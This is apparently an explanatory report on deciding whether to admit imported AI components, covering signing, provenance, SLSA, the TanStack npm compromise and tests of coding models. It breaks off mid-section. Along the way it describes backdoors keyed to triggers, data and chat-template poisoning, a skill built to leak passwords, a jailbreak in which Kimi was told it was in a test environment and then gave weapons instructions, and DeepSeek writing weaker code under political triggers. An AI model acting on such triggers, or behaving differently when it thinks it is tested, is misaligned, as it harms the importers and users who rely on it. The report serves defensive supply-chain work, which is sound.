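# Deciding whether to admit an imported AI component: provenance and local testing

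## Imported AI components and the two grounds for trusting them

Organisations that build with artificial intelligence usually make only part of what they run. They download language models, datasets, and packages of instructions for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools as well as producing text. Each of these is an AI component, an artifact that one party (the supplier) has released and another (the importer) takes into its own system. Before switching a component on, the importer has to decide whether to trust it. It can rely on where the component came from or on how it behaved in the importer's own tests.

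Much of this traffic runs through public hubs, websites where anyone can publish a model for others to download. Hugging Face (2026), which operates one of the best known, counted 13 million users, more than 2 million public models and over 500,000 public datasets in 2025. Many of the models are reworked versions of others. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen family alone had more than 300,000 derivatives. Derivatives are hard to trace. According to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), Hugging Face uploaders don't have to name the parent model, nobody verifies the name if they do, and more than 60% of models on the hub document no parent.

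### What gets imported

The central component is usually a set of weights, the numerical parameters that training produces and that determine a model's output. An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run. Weights usually come with other files in the same repository, such as a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes, and code for loading the model. Natanzi and Tang (2026) note in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that loading code can execute as soon as the importer opens the model, and that a manipulated tokenizer can change how dangerous strings are split.

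An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes how a base model behaves. It leaves the base model's own files untouched, so an importer who checks only those files will find nothing wrong. A quantised copy is a model with its weights rounded to lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Natanzi and Tang note that the field has no reliable certificate that a model's safety training survives quantisation or the merging of an adapter. For decisions about trust, a quantised copy of a well-tested model is therefore a new component.

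A harmful dataset causes damage when the importer trains a model on it or lets a model look things up in it. Poisoned examples can teach a model unwanted behaviour, and a retrieved document can contain text that the model treats as an instruction.

Tools and skills affect an agent's actions more directly. A tool is a function that an agent can call, for instance to send an email or query a database, and the model reads its written description while planning. A skill is a package of instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent loads to do a kind of task. In March 2026, Li, Guo and colleagues collected all 48,682 skills in ClawHub, the largest public skill registry, and found executable code in 44.3% of them; the rest were plain language (*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, 2026). When an agent uses a skill, the surrounding software runs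 the resulting commands on the user's machine with the user's privileges, so a bad skill could reach anything the user can.

With a hosted model, the supplier keeps the weights and the importer sends requests over a network. The importer receives no model files that could compromise its machine, but it also has no fixed copy to test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a work on outside assessment of AI companies, reports that evaluators have encountered providers that swap in quantised or weaker models under heavy load without notice, and updates in the middle of an evaluation that invalidate the earlier results.

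Suppose a software company wants a coding model and finds one on a public hub that a third party made by fine-tuning an existing open-weight model (training it further on extra examples). The page also offers a skill that lets the model change the company's database, such as by adding columns, restructuring tables, or updating records. Without the skill, the model can do no worse than write bad code, which a programmer might catch in review. The skill means that a bad output can destroy customer records before anyone has read it. The company knows little beyond the supplier's account name and what the supplier wrote on the page.

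### Four questions about one component

"Can we trust it?" is too vague for the company to act on. It breaks down into four questions:

1. Are these the bytes the supplier released?
2. Do the files attack the machine that loads them?
3. Does the component hide harmful behaviour?
4. Does it do this importer's job well enough?

Any combination of answers is possible. For example, an authentic file can contain malware, and a harmless model can be useless for the job.

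Provenance, the record of who made a component, from what and by what process, helps the company establish whether the bytes are authentic. The record relies on digests, signatures and attestations. A digest is a short value computed from a file's bytes, which changes if the file changes. A signature is a cryptographic value showing that the holder of a given key or identity endorsed a given digest. An attestation is a signed statement about a component, such as how the supplier built it or which tests it passed. With a digest and a signature, the company can establish that its download matches, byte for byte, what the supplier's account released. Testing cannot reliably establish this, because a tampered copy could score as well as the original on every test the company thinks of running. However, a provenance record can contain false statements. If the supplier signs a false statement about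 which base model it started from, the signature will still verify.

To find out whether the files attack the machine, the importer has to inspect the file format, any bundled code and what happens when the component is loaded in isolation. A signature identifies the party who endorsed the files, and that party may have endorsed malware, knowingly or not. Honest suppliers also ship dangerous mistakes. Li, Guo and colleagues looked only for flaws that well-meaning authors had left behind. They confirmed 315 skills that could execute input from the agent as a command or as code. When they reproduced 22 such flaws in an isolated environment, 21 were exploitable from end to end. Checking provenance would not have revealed these flaws, because they were in the genuine files.

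Hidden harmful behaviour is the hardest of the four. The standard case is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or condition, the trigger, is present. The company's coding model might write sound code for months and then insert a security hole whenever a certain library name appears in a file. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, state that integrity checks alone cannot rule this out. If the backdoor was there when the supplier signed the component, the signature covers it too. *AI Identity* (2026) similarly says that provenance can prove where an agent came from and how it was built, but not why it acts as it does. Only a test gives direct evidence about behaviour. A test that sets off the backdoor proves it exists, but a clean result may mean only that the importer never found the trigger. Provenance does help indirectly,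 by narrowing down who had the opportunity to plant a backdoor.

Competence needs local evaluation, which means testing by the importer, on its own tasks and in the configuration it will use. A model that does well on public coding problems may do badly on the company's fifteen-year-old codebase, and a record of the model's origin would not reveal this. Such failures are common and mostly innocent. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) audited a random sample of 80 public adapters, 40 for each of two families of base model, and found that only 6 (7.5%) passed for the base model they were supposed to fit. Among the adapters that loaded, 66% targeted a different base model, and another 18% had added weights so close to zero that they could hardly have changed anything. The result shows how often an importer would go wrong by attaching a downloaded adapter without checking it. The share of adapters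 that work is likely higher than 7.5%, because many of those that failed would be fine on the base model they were made for. An accurate record of each adapter's base model would have screened out most of the mismatches before any test. Provenance can therefore sometimes rule a component out, but the importer still has to test whether it suits the job.

| Question | What provenance contributes | What a test or inspection contributes |
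|---|---|---|
| Are these the supplier's bytes? | A direct answer, if the supplier signed them | Very little |
| Do the files attack the machine? | The identity of whoever endorsed them | Direct evidence, from reading the files and loading them in isolation |
| Is there hidden harmful behaviour? | A shorter list of people who could have planted it | Proof if the trigger fires, weak reassurance if it does not |
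| Is it good enough for this job? | Early warning of an obvious mismatch | A direct answer, for the tasks tested |

### Accept on origin, or distrust until tested

An importer that relied only on the first ground, provenance, would accept any component whose origin is verified. It would keep a list of the suppliers and build systems it trusts, check each arriving component against the list, and admit whatever matches.

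The case for relying on provenance is largely about scale. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for software supply-chain security, and one of its guiding principles is "Trust platforms, verify artifacts". A security engineer carefully examines a build platform once, and software can then automatically verify everything that platform signs. The human work stays nearly constant however many artifacts come through, whereas an importer with hundreds of frequently updated components can't realistically study each one by hand. A fair point in SLSA is that inspection alone is not enough, because code can change after it is scanned. Without a record linking the scan to the running code, nobody can be sure that the running code is the code that passed. Signing also has a deterrent effect, at least on people with a job or a legal position to lose.

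Suppliers have begun signing AI models. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, has published a format in which one signature covers a model's weights, configuration files and tokenizer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the format as a way for project teams to verify that the models they build on are the ones they trust. Google (2025) says model signing establishes the foundation of trust for machine learning, and expects tamper-proof records to automate much of the response to a compromise. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all of its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025.

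The phrase "the ones they trust" assumes a trust that has to come from somewhere else. SLSA states that it does not address organizations that intentionally produce malicious software, and that it gives no assurance about code quality. This gap may be tolerable when the supplier is a large firm with a contract and a reputation. But the software company in the example is dealing with an account name on a hub. It could verify the signature and still not know whether the person behind the account is careful or honest.

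The opposing view is that a component remains untrusted until it has passed tests in the importer's own setting. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, defends this view for agent skills: "a skill is untrusted code until it is verified", regardless of its signature or registry of origin. A signature shows that someone endorsed the skill at some point, but it is not evidence that the skill behaves as described. Metere compares relying on a signature this way to assuming that a program is free of malware because an operating-system vendor signed it.

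There is also a practical argument for verification, and it may be the stronger one. If nobody has verified a skill, a person must approve every irreversible action the agent takes with it, such as deleting a file or sending a payment. People with many requests to review soon approve everything without reading, so the safeguard stops working. If the importer verifies the skill once, in advance, people can focus on actions the verification didn't cover. Metere defines graded verification levels, and only the lowest requires a person to approve every irreversible action.

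Testing before admission also has a limit. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of a mail skill with identical code and interfaces. The code always calls the same send function, and written instructions tell the model how to compose the message. One version's instructions prescribe a fixed template, while the other's ask the model to copy a password from its working context into the email. Suppose the importer's method of examining skills returns the same judgment on both, and an attacker can produce a situation in which the second version leaks the password. *PACE* proves that no sound check that depends on that judgment can then stop supervising the send function for either version. The theorem does not apply if a reviewer notices the odd instruction, because the reviewer then has evidence that distinguishes the versions. However, an attacker chooses the wording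 and will try to choose wording that the reviewer misses. Running the skill a few hundred times does not solve the problem either, since no finite set of runs covers every situation that an attacker might arrange.

Most practical designs therefore combine provenance with local testing. Even much better testing would not remove the need for provenance, because a test result applies only to the exact file tested. If the company tests the coding model on Monday and the supplier replaces the file under the same name on Tuesday, the results describe a model that the company no longer runs, and only a recorded digest will reveal the switch. Metere emphasizes verification but still has the software reject any skill whose signature does not match a signer on the operator's list. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), which starts from provenance, treats signed build records as strong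 evidence of a component's identity and integrity but warns against automatically reading them as proof that a system is safe.

The importer combines the two kinds of evidence at the admission gate, where it allows, quarantines or blocks a component according to stated rules. In the gate that Tan and colleagues propose, software verifies signatures and attestations where the supplier has provided them, refuses unsafe file formats and scans the contents. For risky components, it can also use reports from a trial run. Tan and colleagues do not assume that reliable provenance will always be available, which seems right given the state of the hubs. In their worked case, which is close to the company's situation, a team downloads a third-party model from a public hub, with no signing identity and in a format that can execute code on loading. The gate quarantines the model until someone repackages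 it in a safe format or supplies the missing provenance. The gate is a design with an evaluation plan, and there are no results yet on how well it would work. Repackaging the company's model would deal with code that runs on loading, but it would leave any backdoor in the weights intact, and the company still wouldn't know whether the model can handle its database.

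## Verifying who released a component and that it is unaltered

The software company in the example has found a coding model on a public hub and wants to know whether the files it downloads are the ones the supplier released. If the supplier has signed the model and published a record of how it was built, the company can hash every file, compare the digests with the supplier's list, check the signature on the list, check that the signer is the one it expected, look for the signature in a public log, and then read the build record. The order matters because a build record for a given digest is of no use until the company knows that its own file has that digest.

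### Digests and the manifest

A hash function such as SHA-256 computes a 256-bit digest from a file of any size, and there is no publicly known practical way to make a second file with the same digest. A match therefore shows that the company's file is identical to the one somebody hashed earlier, but not who hashed it. If the company gets the expected digest from the same page as the model, an attacker who can replace the model there can also replace the digest.

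A model is a folder of files, so the supplier needs a way to sign them together. Under the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), the supplier signs a manifest, which lists each file's name and digest (a hash of its contents). The company recomputes the digests from its own download, and the check fails if any digest differs. Maruseac and colleagues explain that the signature is stored in a separate file, so the supplier can sign a model of any format without repackaging it.

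Files missing from the manifest get no protection. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), suppliers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and people often edit templates and metadata after signing. A chat template is a short file that arranges the user's message and any standing instructions into the text the model reads. Altering it can change the model's behaviour while the signed weights still verify. The paper's attack depends on such unsigned files, and it fails if the supplier signs the whole bundle and the importer verifies it when running the model.

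Verification can also miss files that somebody adds later. IBM signs its Granite models on an experimental basis and tells users to check, before verifying the signature, that nobody has added, removed or modified any files in their copy.

### The signature and the signer

The supplier signs the manifest with a private key that only they should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key signed exactly this manifest. Whether that was the supplier depends on how well the supplier guarded the key and how the company learned which public key to use.

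Long-lived keys cause trouble in practice. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) found that in 2023, 24.0% of signatures on Maven Central (Java) and 53.1% of those on PyPI (Python), both large registries of ordinary software, were invalid. Problems with public keys, such as expired or missing ones, caused over 99% of these failures. An importer who sees so many harmless failures will be tempted to ignore one that reveals a forged or altered component.

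Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids long-lived keys by relying on accounts that developers already have. Signing a model with it goes roughly as follows:

1. The supplier logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or GitHub. The login service issues a token, a short-lived signed statement of who has logged in. The standard for these tokens is OpenID Connect (OIDC).
2. The supplier's signing program makes a new key pair and sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the account and expires within minutes.
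3. The program signs the manifest and throws the private key away.
4. It enters the signature and the certificate in Rekor, a public log.

People call this keyless signing, although it briefly uses a key. It caught on quickly. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports 46 million signatures within 13 months of Sigstore's public release in 2021. The supplier no longer has a long-term key to lose, but anyone who takes over its login account can sign as the supplier.

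A valid signature can come from anyone, so the company also has to check who signed. Someone who sets up a repository posing as OpenAI's can sign it under their own name. The OMS verification command therefore takes the identity the importer expects and the login service that should have confirmed it. For Granite, the expected signer is granite.preview@ibm.com, an address IBM publishes on its own website. The company's supplier may not publish its signer's address this way. If the address appears only on the hub page, an attacker who controls the page can replace it with their own.

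The company could instead note who signed the first version it accepts and require the same signer from then on, which security engineers call pinning. Pinning cannot show that the first signer was the right one, and a naive rule produces many false alarms. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, applied such a rule to release histories from several software registries. Among packages with at least two keyless-signed releases, 75.8% set off an alert at some point. The main cause was a harmless change in the signing certificate, which for an automated build includes the branch or tag of the code. A tag usually changes with every version, so the company would do better to pin the repository and the build script and ignore the tag.

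### The transparency log

A short-lived certificate has long expired by the time the company downloads the model, so the company needs evidence that the supplier signed while it was still valid. The Rekor log entry provides that evidence by recording the time. Signatures made with an ordinary key can be verified without this step. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the importer just checks the signature with the trusted signer's public key.

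Suppliers who monitor the log can also find out if somebody else signs something under their identity, because the entry is public. Rekor accepts entries for good and bad software alike, so an entry proves that someone signed the software and when, but not that the software is good.

The company also needs a rule for checks that do not finish. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) proposes verifying each model after the download and before the serving software receives it. In its strict mode, the model does not start if the signature is missing or if the verifier crashes or cannot reach the service that anchors its trust. This strictness matters because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. If the company's software only issued a warning when a signature was missing, deleting it would defeat every check described so far. An importer whose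 machines are cut off from the internet can still enforce the rule by using keys or certificates instead of the public log.

### The build attestation

The company now knows that its files match what a certain person or account signed, but not how those files were produced. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that hubs don't indicate whether an uploaded model matches what came out of training. They recommend signing the model during training and checking the signature at every later use, including when someone builds another model from it. If the supplier signs a week later on a laptop, malware on the laptop could swap the weights first, and the signature would cover the swapped version.

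Build attestations cover some of this gap. Most follow a format called in-toto. An in-toto statement has a subject, which is a list of files with their digests, and a predicate, which is whatever the signer asserts about them. The statement goes into a signed envelope so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. OMS signatures are in-toto statements in such an envelope. A supplier could also use the format to sign test results. A valid attestation proves only that the signer made the statement about these exact files.

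The supply-chain specification SLSA defines a predicate for recording builds. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), it covers the builder's identity, the build instructions and parameters, the environment variables, and the digests of everything the build depended on. The company could use this record to check that an expected build service made the model and that it started from the base model the supplier names.

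How far the company can believe the record depends on who could have tampered with it, and SLSA grades build services accordingly. Build Level 1 requires only that a provenance record exists. At Level 2, the build runs on a hosted service, which signs the record. An impostor who registers a package under a confusingly similar name therefore can't obtain a signed record that leads back to the genuine source repository. But the developers still control the build environment, and anyone who can influence it can compromise the result. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that builds can't affect one another or access the secrets the service uses for signing. SLSA describes this as a shift in the importer's trust from each individual developer to the platform.

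These levels apply to AI if training counts as a build. Google treats training this way, with the training data as a dependency, and concludes that SLSA needs no special extension for machine learning. But it acknowledges that describing datasets and pretrained models as dependencies needs more work, and it recommends existing build services only for training that doesn't need specialised AI chips. Fine-tuning a coding model normally needs them, so the company's supplier, even if conscientious, may have had no convenient way to get a Level 3 record.

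### AI bills of materials

A bill of materials for an AI product lists its base model, datasets, software libraries and often its training settings. CycloneDX, a common format for software bills of materials, has a version for machine learning. The company could use a bill of materials to check quickly whether its model depends on a dataset that has turned out to be poisoned, or on a base model whose licence forbids commercial use.

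If the supplier fills in the bill of materials by hand, signing it adds little, because the supplier may have forgotten a dataset or left one out on purpose. *AIBoMGen* (2026) therefore has the training platform write the bill. A developer submits a model, a dataset and parameters, and the platform runs the training, produces the bill, signs it and links it to an in-toto attestation. An importer can upload the bill to have the platform check its structure, its signature and the attestation behind it, or compare the digest of a single file with the one in the attestation. A pass shows that this platform recorded these inputs for this output, but not that the dataset was clean. The system is a proof of concept and so far handles only classification and regression on tables and images, so it would not help with a language model.

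### Quantised copies

Many importers run a quantised (rounded) copy of a model, usually made by a third party, instead of the files the developer signed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines how well an outsider can check such copies in GGUF, a popular file format for running models locally.

They describe the copy as the output of a function, Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E). Here W is the full-precision weights, θ the rounding recipe, C a set of statistics that indicate which weights matter most, M the tokenizer and other accompanying files, and E the environment in which the software ran, including compiler settings. An outsider who knows all the inputs can redo the conversion and compare digests. If any input is missing, a mismatch could mean tampering or just a different compiler.

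Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained suitable files. None of the 198 included enough information to repeat the conversion, but the GGUF format has no field for the build environment, and the source material was available for 148 of them. For four repositories that disclosed their inputs, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the files in a common 4-bit format from the published information alone. After they supplied two undisclosed settings, 7 of 8 files matched bit for bit on one type of processor and 5 of 8 on another. The copies are therefore often reproducible in principle, and publishers could make them checkable by recording a few more details.

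The third party's signature would show who published the copy, but not that the copy is faithful, because a dishonest converter can sign a tampered one. A draft standard for attesting the life cycle of AI models would record digests of the source weights, the copy and the conversion tool, and a tolerance for error in each layer. Liu and Tsai found that a small, targeted edit can stay below a statistical threshold of this kind, so they recommend exact reproduction. Even exact reproduction gives no protection if the original weights were malicious. The company's simplest option is probably to download the signed full-precision weights and quantise them itself.

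### How many suppliers sign, and who checks

For a long time, very few publishers on model hubs signed their work. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) found signed commits (recorded changes to a repository) in 132 of the 63,182 model repositories in an August 2022 snapshot of Hugging Face. Only 199 of 6,243 organisations had verified their identity with the hub. Schorlemmer and colleagues counted individual commits a year later and found that about 1,240 of 2.02 million were signed, 296 of them with valid signatures. Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on the hub's own check of whether a signature was valid.

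These older counts predate OMS and cover commits, whereas an OMS signature covers the finished model. The more recent figures are for ordinary software. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) counted signatures among 5.87 billion public commits, and Santos-Grueiro measured how many regularly updated packages have build provenance for at least one release. npm is the main registry for JavaScript.

| Where | Measure | Period | Share |
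|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Model repositories with signed commits | August 2022 | 0.21% |
| Hugging Face | Signed commits | 2023 | 0.06% |
| Maven Central | Signed files | 2023 | 97.1% |
| Public code repositories | Signed commits | Up to 2026 | 17.59% |
| npm | Sampled packages with provenance | 2024 to 2026 | 43% |
| PyPI | Sampled packages with provenance | 2024 to 2026 | 40% |

The rows measure different things, so the exact gaps between them mean little. Maven Central stands out because it requires signatures. Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that registry policy has a large effect on how many people sign, and they found no effect from news of major attacks. If that holds for models, signing will stay rare on model hubs until they require it or do it automatically.

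OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that OMS is now part of Google's Kaggle hub and of NVIDIA's catalogue, where NVIDIA signs each version of a model separately. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that includes Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, has published three maturity levels for model signing, which are unrelated to SLSA's levels. At the first level, the supplier signs the model as a single artifact, and importers can check its origin and integrity. At the second, the model's signature links to those on the datasets and base models behind it, so importers can trace its lineage. At the third, the supplier attaches structured attestations, which the importer's software automatically checks against its rules. CoSAI goes too far in expecting automated verification to eliminate manual security reviews, because reviewers look for dangerous behaviour and code, and a signature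 check does not.

NVIDIA has extended signing to agent skills, which matters to the company because its model comes with a skill for changing the database. NVIDIA calls a skill "verified" once it has catalogued the skill, scanned it for known risks, signed it, and documented its owner, dependencies and known limitations in a skill card. Standardised measurements of how well the skills work are still to come. Metere used "verified" in a stronger sense, to mean that someone had shown the skill to behave as described. The card would identify who maintains the company's database skill, but it would not show whether the skill can restructure a table without losing rows.

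NVIDIA's signature covers every file in the skill's folder, but the company's example verification command includes an option to ignore unsigned files. Judging by its name, the option would let the check pass even if someone had added a script to the folder after signing. An agent might still find and run that script. A cautious importer would leave the option out or delete every file that isn't in the manifest.

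These safeguards only help if someone checks them, and AI agents increasingly install the software. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, asked three AI models to install six research software projects, in copies with and without trust signals such as signatures, build attestations and bills of materials. The assistant opened at least one of these before installing in only 9 of 1,920 trials, and it never ran a verification command. Some copies had a signature from an identity the project had not declared, as a hijacked release would, but an assistant can't notice this without verifying the signature. More capable models were no better. In a smaller follow-up with leading models, the most capable one, which cost a dollar per trial, also verified nothing.

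The instructions in these trials only asked for an installation, so the result shows what the assistants did by default. They might well have checked if told to. But Shan seems right to conclude that the check belongs in the program that runs the assistant. The company should have its download software refuse unverified files rather than rely on the assistant to check them.

### The TanStack attack

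On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all with valid attestations, under the name of TanStack, a maker of popular JavaScript libraries. The packages were conventional software rather than AI models, but their release process relied on the same kind of identity-based signing that suppliers now use for AI models.

TanStack published its releases through GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's build scripts. The project had configured npm to accept releases from one script in its repository. When that script ran, it could obtain a short-lived token and publish with it, so the attacker did not need a stolen npm password. TanStack's own account, Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026), describes the sequence in detail.

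On 10 May the attacker copied a TanStack repository under another name, so that the copy would be hard to find, and added a malicious file to it. The next morning they proposed a change to the original repository, as outsiders can in any open project. Normally a maintainer has to approve a newcomer's change before any build runs on it. But TanStack's script for measuring package size used a setting called pull_request_target, so it built the attacker's code without approval and with access to resources of the main project.

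Before trying to publish anything, the attacker's code altered a cache, a store of downloaded packages that GitHub keeps so that later builds run faster. The size-measuring script and the release script shared this cache, and the attacker's code saved 1.1 GB of data under the exact name that the release script would look for. Two minutes after GitHub saved the cache, the attacker removed all the edits from the proposed change and closed it, leaving little for a maintainer to see.

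Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release script. The script loaded the poisoned cache, and the malware in it searched the memory of the build process, copied the publishing token and sent malicious packages directly to npm. The regular publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed. A second run sent more malicious packages a few minutes later. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, each of the 42 packages received two malicious versions.

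The security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), reports that the malware collected passwords and keys for cloud services, GitHub and npm from the machines of people who installed the infected packages, and sent them out over an encrypted messaging network. It then looked up which other packages the victim maintained and republished those with the same malware inside, which spread the attack beyond TanStack. SLSA counts more than 170 affected packages, including some under the name of Mistral AI, the French model developer, so importers of AI components could also have encountered the malware. Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software, was another victim. According to its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*, outside investigators began work there on 1 June and found no evidence of tampering in the code the company delivers to users.

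TanStack had no alarm of its own, and an outside researcher reported the packages at about 19:50, half an hour after the first ones appeared. Linsley also thinks it was lucky that the malware broke the project's tests, since a version that didn't break them could have kept publishing for hours.

*A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists an earlier attack on Ultralytics, which makes computer-vision models, that combined the same setting with a poisoned cache.

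An importer who followed every step in this section would have accepted the packages, because the digests matched and the signature was valid and came from the expected signer. The attestation also listed the correct repository, build service and script.

### SLSA's reply and the limits of Level 3

SLSA says the packages' attestations were genuine but the build platform reached only Level 2, although several reports described them as "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations". Level 3 requires that a build cannot plant false entries in a cache that another build uses, get at the platform's signing secrets, or influence the environment of a later build. The attack broke all three rules. If the platform had enforced them, the poisoned cache would not have reached the release script.

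SLSA has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its argument is sound because the three rules correspond closely to the steps in TanStack's own account. SLSA claims only that Level 3 would have blocked this route. The unsafe setting that let the attacker in is outside SLSA's scope, and an attacker with that kind of access might have found another route. SLSA also admits that Level 3 shifts trust rather than removing it. On GitHub, developers reach Level 3 by handing the build to a shared script, so everyone then depends on whoever controls that script. An importer therefore needs to find out which level a build service actually meets, because a valid attestation doesn't show this.

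Even a perfect Level 3 build does not show that whoever wrote the source meant well. Isolation ensures that the platform faithfully turns the given inputs into the output. Suppose the company's supplier had trained the coding model on a Level 3 platform, using a dataset that included a few hundred examples of code with a deliberate security hole. The platform would have run the training correctly and recorded the right digest for the dataset, so every statement in the attestation would be true, but the model would still have learned to write code with that hole. SLSA's newer Source Track records whether somebody reviewed a change and which accounts took part. This hinders an outsider who breaks into a project, but it does little against a dishonest supplier or a lone developer whose work nobody reviews.

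Some measures outside the attestation would have helped against the TanStack attack. Both runs that published malware ended in failure, so an alert for packages from failed runs would have caught them within minutes. SLSA also recommends rebuilders, independent parties who build the same source on their own machines and compare the results. Rebuilding is much harder for AI models, because retraining takes far more compute than recompiling and rarely produces the same bytes twice.

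An importer can also compare a new release with the supplier's earlier ones. Since November 2025, the package installer pnpm has offered a setting that refuses any version with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier version had. Santos-Grueiro found that the setting blocked 1.6% of popular packages, mostly because of one harmless security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. The setting can work only if earlier versions had such evidence, as they did for 17.5% of the attacked packages in a census of npm malware. It would not have stopped the TanStack releases, because their evidence was as strong as before.

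Waiting did better in Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction of 12 incidents with stolen credentials. A strict one-day delay before installing anything new would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases, because somebody noticed and removed them in time. It would most likely also have kept out the TanStack packages, which were not in the sample but which outsiders spotted within the hour. However, security fixes would also arrive a day late, and the delay only helps if other people examine the release in the meantime. Thousands of developers and several security firms watch popular npm packages, but few people are likely to examine an obscure coding model on a hub. A backdoor in its weights could go unnoticed for months, so a day's delay would achieve very little for the company's model.

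## Accepting or excluding a component because of its maker

If every check in the previous section succeeds, the software company knows who signed its coding model. The name helps the company decide whether to admit the model only if it is evidence about the model itself. People draw conclusions from a maker's popularity, record and country, and these conclusions deserve very different amounts of trust.

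### Popularity

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that detects and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). By 7 May an imitation had reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the imitator copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation, and added an instruction to run a start-up script.

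The script first produced fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. It then called a function whose name suggested an integrity check, but which fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows machines, the command led to a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the command was hosted outside the repository, the attacker could change the malware without altering any of the repository's files.

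The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The security firm HiddenLayer thinks the numbers were almost certainly inflated, so the download count isn't a reliable measure of how many people ran the malware. The firm also found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical loader and names based on well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

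Real popularity has some value, because a fault that thousands of people could run into is likely to be found. But that takes time, and one attacker with a script can raise the counter on a web page as much as thousands of careful users would. Checking the publisher's name would have worked much better here, because OpenAI publishes its model under the account "openai" and the imitation came from "Open-OSS".

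### The maker's record

A maker's good record is better evidence than a download count if it concerns the kind of work the importer needs. But even the most respected makers release models that write insecure code. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) describes a test by DryRun Security in which coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each built two applications from realistic specifications. Of the 30 sets of changes the agents submitted, 26 contained at least one vulnerability. DryRun sells code review and found the flaws with its own tool, and the prompts gave no security guidance. Still, a company that merged these changes because it trusted the maker would have accepted a vulnerability in most cases.

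Rankings also depend heavily on the test. Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in software, regularly gives models short coding tasks and counts how often the result is secure. In its October 2026 results, summarised in TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first with a pass rate of 73%, against an average of 62%. Secure Code Warrior, which sells training in secure coding, had models build whole applications. Claude Opus 5.5 had a mean risk score of 43.6 and cost $8.17 a run, while GPT 6 Luna, a budget model, scored a much safer 19.4 and cost $0.10. Across the study's 11 programming frameworks, 15 different models came first or tied for first at least once.

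Some makers do show a pattern across their models. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat several Western models in Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), and the earlier K2.5 did best in the Booz Allen tests described below. These results are a modest reason to expect fairly secure code from the next Kimi model. But CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the security firm Mindgard got Kimi 2.6 to bypass its safety rules by telling it that it was in a test environment, and it then gave instructions for making bombs and nerve agents. This weakness would matter a great deal to an importer building a public chatbot, and the coding results would not have revealed it.

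A maker's record also describes only what the maker did while it controlled its own releases. TanStack had a good reputation when an attacker published malware under its name.

### The maker's country and the Booz Allen tests

The worry about Chinese coding models is that they might write worse code for some customers than for others. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) provided early evidence. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 the same programming request with and without an extra phrase about the user or a political subject (Uren, 2025, *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*). For example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when the request mentioned Tibet and 19% of the time without the extra phrase (quoted in Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*).

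Booz Allen, a US consulting firm that works for the government and sells AI evaluation, tried the idea on more models in May 2026. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), covers more than 2,800 trials of four Chinese models (Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The coding tasks were to write a new program, add a feature to an existing one, or audit a program in which the testers had planted ten flaws. The testers kept the task the same from trial to trial and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the request. In the main comparison, they either named no customer in the prompt or wrote that the code was for a US federal agency.

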